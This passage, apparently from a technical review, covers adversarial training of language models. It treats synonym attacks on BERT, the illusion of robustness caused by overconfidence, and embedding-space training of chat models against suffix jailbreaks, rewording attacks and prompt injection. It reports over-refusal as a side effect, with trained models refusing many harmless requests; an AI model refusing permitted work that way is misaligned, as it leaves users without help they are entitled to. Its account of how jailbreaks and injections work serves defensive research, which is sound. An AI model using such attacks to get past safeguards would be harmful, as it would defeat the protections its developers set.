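Li and colleagues measured what happens to BERT on AGNEWS when the defender has a different list. The attacker took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender from ordinary word vectors. The figures are accuracy under TextFooler:

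| Defence | Different lists | Attacker's list |
|---|---|---|
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 |

SAFER, which makes random synonym replacements and averages the model's answers, depends on the list in the same way. The two lists were fairly similar, since 73% of the defender's synonyms for words that both lists covered were also on the attacker's list. But a defender needs to have trained on most of the synonyms the attacker might use, and Li and colleagues don't report what share of the attacker's synonyms were on the defender's list.

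A real attacker can choose any source of synonyms, so they recommend testing without a list shared by attacker and defender. In the same test, FreeLB++ reached 51.5% without any list, more than either region-based method scored with the attacker's own list. Given these results, I see little reason to prefer synonym regions unless the defender can control which words an attacker may use.

### Apparent robustness from overconfidence

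If a model's confidence hardly moves when words change, a word-substitution attack can't tell which replacements are working, and the model appears robust.

Suppose a two-class model scores the right answer 2 higher than the wrong one, which gives the right answer a probability of 88%. A replacement that reduces the difference to 1 lowers the probability to 73%, so the attacker knows to keep it. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the model gives the same answers, but the differences become 200 and 100, and a computer rounds both probabilities to 1. The attacker then sees no change and may discard a useful replacement.

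Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this can happen by accident. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and in some runs they added gradient normalisation, which they took from an adversarial training method for images. The normalisation made the models almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. They then had the attacker divide the model's scores by a constant, chosen to make the probabilities realistic on held-out data. The attacker used this rescaled copy to search for altered texts, then tried them on the original model.

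| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | – |
| Ordinary, scores multiplied afterwards | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 19.9 | – |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 19.5 | – |

Almost all of the gain vanished. The gradient normalisation had the same effect on a model trained without perturbations, so it is not the division by the norm in the PGD update. Models trained with PGD and FreeLB but without this normalisation had normal confidence and gained only about two points, much like FreeLB++ on the same kind of snippets in Formento and colleagues' test.

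Raina and colleagues also found an improvement that remained after rescaling. Dividing the scores by 200 during training makes the model push the scores of different answers farther apart. Combined with gradient normalisation, but without any perturbations, this gave 26.8% under TextFooler after rescaling. Adding it to PGD gave 24.6%, so the embedding perturbations had no visible benefit here.

Li and colleagues had already noticed a related problem with defences that combine many predictions. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. Votes are often nearly unanimous, so replacing a single word rarely changes the count, and the attacker again has no feedback to guide its search. For this reason, they warn against comparing voting methods with others.

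Neither they nor Yang and colleagues report tests with rescaled scores. This omission matters most for the 70.8% on IMDB, because 30 epochs of fine-tuning could well make BERT overconfident. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned for 30 epochs without perturbations, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from long training alone.

Yang and colleagues report results under GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search over possible replacements. Accuracy was 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AGNEWS, compared with 0.4% on each for ordinary training. These results suggest that the robustness is partly real, but they are not conclusive, because an overconfident model has gradients close to zero, which could misdirect GBDA's search too.

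### How much the attacker may change

Accuracy under attack can depend more on the limits placed on the attacker than on the defence. Xu and colleagues ran each attack with and without the limits that Li and colleagues had proposed. On IMDB, FreeLB++ had 48.2% accuracy against TextFooler with the limits and 15.8% without them, while undefended BERT had 26.9% and 8.5%. On SST-2, the advantage of FreeLB++ almost disappeared without the limits, when it had 13.3% accuracy and undefended BERT had 11.8%.

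Neither the unlimited nor the limited attack measures the model's true robustness. An unlimited attacker may replace so many words that the right answer changes, and the model's new answer is then wrongly counted as an error. Hauser and colleagues found that most such attacks change the meaning, which suggests that this is common. The limits exclude some alterations that a reader would accept. Accuracy under attack is therefore useful mainly for comparing models within one experiment, and percentages from different papers aren't directly comparable.

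### Tests since 2025

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, also finds that the standard methods have small effects. On one of its data sets, BERT-base had 6.6% accuracy under TextFooler with ordinary training, 8.7% with PGD and 8.6% with FreeLB. Under TextBugger, the figures were 28.1%, 34.3% and 31.8%. PGD also raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and FreeLB by 0.4. As Altinisik and colleagues' results would suggest, both methods acted as modest regularisers and had little value as defences.

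*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score texts, such as those that reorder search results. It reports that PGD training and training against token swaps do not reliably protect against content injection, where the attacker inserts material instead of replacing words. Training on injected content protects better against injection but usually transfers less to word replacements. Most of the adversarial training methods it tested kept or improved performance on ordinary inputs.

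## Training chat models against harmful prompts in embedding space

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get an answer anyway by altering the request. Some attacks append a string of tokens chosen using the model's gradients. Others use a second language model to reword the request until the chat model complies. Researchers use continuous adversarial training to make refusals hold under such attacks. This training only has to preserve accuracy on ordinary text, but it needs a stronger search for adversarial perturbations, usually about ten gradient steps.

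### Perturbing a harmful request

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two such methods, CAT and CAPO, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always the same short refusal. A perturbation that merely made the refusal less likely might produce harmless nonsense. The search therefore raises the probability p of the specific harmful reply:

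δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | X + δₜ)) )

Each token of the request has its own L2 ball around its embedding. The paper gives radii of 5% to 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings, although its appendix lists 30% for CAT on the two smallest models. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so even the largest balls will rarely contain another token's embedding.

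CAT then changes the weights to minimise

½ [ log p(ŷ | X + δ) − log p(y | X + δ) ] − log p(yᵤ | Xᵤ)

The bracketed terms make the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely under the perturbation. The last term is the ordinary loss on conversations unrelated to safety, which make up seven eighths of the training data. The term for the harmful reply can decrease without bound as the reply's probability approaches zero. In early experiments, this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten both safety terms once they fall below a threshold.

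CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original model, whose probabilities p₀ come from the unperturbed request:

h = log [ p(y | X + δ) / p₀(y | X) ] − log [ p(ŷ | X + δ) / p₀(ŷ | X) ]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, it is lowest at h = 2, where the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful reply has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Increasing h further raises the loss again, which helps keep the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

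### Ten steps and what they cost

CAT and CAPO both take ten steps, while FreeLB takes two or three and SMART, ALUM and Miyato and colleagues' method take one. The extra steps add less computation in CAT than the number ten suggests, because only the harmful requests need a search. By the paper's count, a batch needs 70 forward passes without the search and 150 with it, and the same number of backward passes in each case. In CAPO every example is a harmful request, so the search raises the count from 128 to 768.

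The main alternative at the time was R2D2, which trains on strings of real tokens. Finding one such string takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, while finding an embedding perturbation takes 10 of each. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold saving advertised in the paper matches the ratio for CAPO, while the ratio for CAT is about 708.

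Ten steps may not be necessary. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma, a small chat model, using CAPO with a single step as long as the radius. This lowered the success rate of a suffix attack by 62.5 percentage points, while ten-step training lowered it by 52.5, a difference of four of the 40 test requests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten. The single step covers the full radius, whereas ten short steps may end inside it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the perturbation's size. Training with the same loss and no perturbation lowered attack success by only 2.5 points, which shows that the perturbations matter.

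### Results against suffixes and rewording

The table gives the percentage of the 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10.

| Model | Training | Suffix attack | Rewording attack | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
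| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |

Suffix attacks became much less successful on every model, even though no suffix appeared in training. CAT gave no protection against rewording on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral-7B. The ball around the original request generally contains no point that corresponds to a reworded version.

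Xhonneux and colleagues also compared the loss under embedding attacks with the loss under suffix attacks and found a correlation of 0.99. They suggest using the embedding attack as a proxy for the suffix attack because it takes less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four data points, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Perturbing hidden layers

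Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors inside the network, either alone or together with the input embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four evenly spaced layers, limiting the perturbation at each layer to its own L2 radius. As in CAT, PGD searches for perturbations that produce a specific harmful reply. They expected hidden layers to be a better target because models represent more abstract features there.

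In their jailbreak experiments, they perturbed the embeddings and the hidden layers together. This took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, the same as perturbing the embeddings alone. A one-step search would take only about twice as many passes as plain refusal training.

On Llama-3-8B, a suffix attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after plain refusal training and 0.9% with the perturbations added. A rewording attack succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time against the same three models. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. None of these runs perturbed only the embeddings, so they can't show how much perturbing the hidden layers contributed.

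Sheshadri and colleagues also compare their method with R2D2 in GPU hours, a more practical measure than passes. On Llama-2-7B, their method took about 730 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Pass counts exaggerate the saving, probably because processors can test many candidate suffixes in parallel.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks on each of 40 harmful requests. At least one attack worked on 40% of the requests with a released latent-trained Llama-3-8B, but on 67.5% when they trained the model themselves with the public code.

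### Adding paraphrases

MixAT searches for perturbations in a region closer to the rewording attacks. In about half of the training batches, it first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for a perturbation around the paraphrase. In the other half, it perturbs the original request. MixAT uses CAT's settings unless otherwise noted in the paper, which implies ten gradient steps.

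For the chat model Zephyr-7B, the results in percent were:

| Training | Suffix attack | Rewording attack | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Perturbed requests (CAT) | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases without perturbations | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Perturbed requests and unperturbed paraphrases | 10.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
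| Perturbed requests and perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

Training with perturbations protected mainly against adversarial suffixes, while training on paraphrases helped mainly against rewording, so using both left far fewer requests vulnerable to any attack. On Zephyr-7B, perturbing the paraphrases also reduced unnecessary refusals.

The paper reports that training cost about $11 with MixAT and $20 with CAT. But MixAT used 300 weight updates, compared with 760 for CAT, and each MixAT update took longer. Adding suffixes of real tokens to a tenth of the training examples lowered the success rate of suffix attacks to 2.5%, but raised the training time on one processor from about 2 hours to 16.

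Computing new attacks throughout training seems to matter here. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all of them in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. In Yang and colleagues' work on film reviews, perturbations a few epochs old worked almost as well as new ones. A perturbation prepared before any training is less likely to still work, because the model has changed much more by the time it is used.

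Results on 40 requests also vary between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a rewording attack succeeded 10% of the time on their Zephyr model and 60% of the time on the one trained with R2D2. Dékány and colleagues ran the same attack on the released models and found rates of 42.5% and 7.5%, which reverses the ranking.

### Refusing harmless requests

Training with embedding perturbations often improved a BERT classifier's accuracy on ordinary text, but it mostly makes chat models less useful, often because they refuse too much. The harmless requests in the Zephyr table come from XSTest, a set of 250 questions that resemble harmful ones. After CAT, Zephyr answered half of them. On Llama-3-8B, the original model answered 98%, the CAT model 48.4% and the MixAT model 40%. MixAT's paper describes its trade-off as superior to those of earlier methods. MixAT does lower attack success more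 than they do, but a chat model that refuses three out of five harmless questions like these would be hard to use.

Multiple-choice tests can miss refusals of harmless requests because they usually omit the markers that structure a conversation, and the models have learned to refuse mainly when those markers are present. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave three versions of Zephyr 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the original model refused none, the CAT model 217 and the R2D2 model 308. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data had mostly been commands, so it had partly learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

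After training, developers can still adjust how readily the model refuses. CAT and MixAT use LoRA, which adds pairs of matrices to the model, and Dékány and colleagues multiplied one matrix in each pair by a constant. For MixAT, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Constants above 1 led to many more refusals.

The radius should offer a similar choice, but the published evidence is contradictory. The main text of the CAT paper says a larger radius made Gemma more robust and less useful, but the appendix describes the same experiment with both effects reversed.

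### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

The balls rarely contain other tokens, so it is not obvious why training in them should protect against altered text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a connection between such training and protection against altered text for a much simpler model.

In this setting, a prompt is a list of N worked examples followed by a question. Each example is a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and the question is a new vector x, for which the model has to predict w · x. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples. The model multiplies every vector by an embedding matrix W, then applies one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different positions.

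During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the last M examples themselves, before the embedding, by up to ρ each. These stand for the tokens that a suffix attack controls. Fu and Wang couldn't solve the training problem exactly, so they replaced its loss with a larger quantity that they could minimise by formula. For the resulting model, they proved that

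error under attack ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. O(·) omits constant factors. For a given W, a larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller, so perturbing the embeddings lowers the bound on the error caused by changes to the inputs.

The one-dimensional case shows where the protection comes from. Suppose that each input is a single number with variance 1, the prompt has many examples, and the embedding multiplies each input by s. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then reduces to

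prediction = s² / (s² + ε²) · w · x

Without perturbations, ε is zero and the prediction is correct. With ε = s, the model predicts half the correct value, and an attacker's changes to the examples also have half their former effect. The model becomes more robust because it relies less on its prompt, and with a very large ε it would predict zero whatever the examples were. The bound allows this because its last term, O(1), includes the constant error of such a model. The result explains some robustness, but it also fits the loss of usefulness seen in real chat models.

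If s grows to ten times ε, the factor returns to 0.99 and the protection almost disappears. Miyato and colleagues closed the same loophole by normalising their embeddings.

Real chat models differ greatly from these assumptions. They have dozens of nonlinear layers, and they write text or refuse rather than estimate a number. In the theory, inputs follow a normal distribution and the attacker can change them continuously, whereas a real attacker has to replace one token with another. The theory's training adversary tries to cause any error, while CAT's search aims at a particular harmful reply. The number of gradient steps doesn't appear in the theory, because a formula replaces the search.

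### The regulariser and its measured effect

The bound is smaller when no singular value of W is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss:

β Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σ̄ is the average singular value, so the penalty pushes the singular values towards one another. The tests covered six chat models, with a radius of 0.05. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval and the success rate of a suffix attack, both in percent. NEFTune was also tested on AlpacaEval, but the win rates here are adjusted for length.

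| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, with penalty | Suffix attack, CAT | Suffix attack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

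The most striking result is the loss of usefulness from CAT alone, especially on Mistral-7B, where the win rate fell from 91% to 16%. Adding the penalty recovered part of the loss on Vicuna and Mistral. On the other four models, it lowered usefulness further but made the suffix attack somewhat less successful. This tradeoff was good on Llama-2, where attack success fell by eight points and usefulness by less than two, but poor on Llama-3.1.

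The penalty may not have caused these changes. Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in their own method, and the lower weight alone could explain the gains in usefulness on Vicuna and Mistral. They don't report a run with a weight of 0.1 and without the penalty. When they varied β from 0.2 to 1 on two models, neither usefulness nor robustness showed a steady trend. They also kept the radius fixed, so the experiments don't test the theorem's main prediction.

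### Giving more weight to hard examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the search alone and change how training combines its results. CAT averages the safety loss over all harmful requests, so a few requests with a high loss can get lost among many easy ones. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the worst reweighting of the examples whose KL divergence from equal weights stays below a limit. This amounts to minimising

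T · log E[ exp(Lᵢ / T) ]

where Lᵢ is the loss on request i and T controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, then with T = 10 they get 45% and 55% of the weight, and with T = 1 they get 12% and 88%. The method adjusts T during training.

On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%, and adding it to CAT lowered the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%. On Zephyr-7B, adding it to MixAT lowered the rate from 1.25% to zero. None of the four attacks used a second model to keep rewording the request in response to refusals, the kind of attack CAT had been weakest against. On Llama-3-8B, a model trained with one version of WARDEN combined with CAT resisted all the attacks but answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests.

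These gains came without changing the number of steps or the radius. So at least for CAPO, a stronger search is not the only way to reduce the remaining failures.

### A negative result on prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the user's request is harmless, but a document or website that the model reads contains instructions from an attacker. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried continuous adversarial training against this threat on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They inserted ten vectors into the attacker's text, starting from the embeddings of ten common words such as "the" and "and". They then adjusted the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The baseline used the same training loss with fixed attack texts and no search.

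| Training attack | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Fixed texts | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Vectors at random places | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| Vectors at random places | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
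| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

All six continuous versions did worse than the fixed texts on attack success. Ten steps protected better than five in every position, but also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a longer search can damage a chat model.

The number of steps again affects how far the search can go as well as how thorough it is. The paper doesn't give a radius, and the optimiser moves each coordinate by roughly 0.0005 per step, so ten steps can move a vector about twice as far as five. The result might have been different if a radius had held the distance constant.

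The test also favoured the baseline because it used fixed attack templates much like those in the baseline's training data. When Chen, Peng and colleagues let an attacker adapt to the model, attacks on the baseline succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. They didn't run adaptive attacks on the continuous versions, so nobody knows whether those versions would resist them better than the baseline.

They then searched for real text instead, using a language model to make 240 attempts at an injection for each training example. With the same loss as the baseline, this lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 29.2%, and a modified loss lowered it to 12.3%. The full training run took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, which is far more compute than CAT needs but feasible for a well-funded laboratory. This weakens the argument that only embedding perturbations take little enough compute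 to train on.
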